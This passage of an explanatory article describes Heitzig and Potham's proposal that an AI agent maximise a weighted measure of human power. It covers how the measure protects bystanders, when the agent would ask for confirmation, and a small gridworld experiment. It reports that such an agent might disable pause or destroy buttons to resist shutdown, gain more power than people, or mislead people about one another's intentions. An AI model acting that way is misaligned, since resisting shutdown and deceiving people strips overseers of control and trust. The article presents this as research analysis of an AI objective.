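where $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each, and an assistant could raise the user to 3 bits by reducing the bystander to 0. The sum of their power would rise from 2 bits to 3, so an assistant maximising the sum would do it. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ falls from 0 to −0.17, so an assistant maximising $P$ would not. No gain for the user, however large, could make up for the bystander's last bit. Gains for two users could, though, and protecting the bystander against larger groups requires a higher $\xi$.

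The agent's full objective adds up this quantity over time and penalises uncertainty and periods when people have little power. The agent uses soft maximisation, favouring better actions without always choosing the best one, in case the measure omits something important.

### What an agent would do with such an objective

Heitzig and Potham use simple models to work out how the agent would likely behave. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying an order. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and their discount factor is 0.99, asking once raises a person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because of the delay and the extra chances to make a mistake. The agent would also commit to particular responses, for example by labelling its buttons, because people can plan better when they know what it will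 do.

The conflict over shutdown remains even though the agent does not value its own options. In the model with a pause button and a destroy button, the agent usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the agent would permanently deprive people of its help. It also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it too often, or if they would lose too much power without the agent. An agent that people depend on heavily therefore has a reason to resist shutdown. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume a small chance that it will start to act randomly or against people's interests, which would give the agent a reason to make people less dependent on it.

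They list other troubling possibilities. An agent doing research for people might gain more power than they do if it alone can understand some of the results. It might also mislead people about one another's intentions when false beliefs would help those people achieve more of their goals.

The measure is also less simple than empowerment. Someone has to supply a set of possible goals that covers every state and a model of how people would act on each goal. Errors in that model could lead the agent to overestimate people's power. Heitzig and Potham also expect disputes over who counts as a human.

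The researchers have so far reported one small experiment, in their 2025 paper. A person stood behind a locked door in a gridworld, and a robot learned to maximise the person's power without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The grid contained nobody else whom the open door could have harmed, and the person could not switch the robot off.
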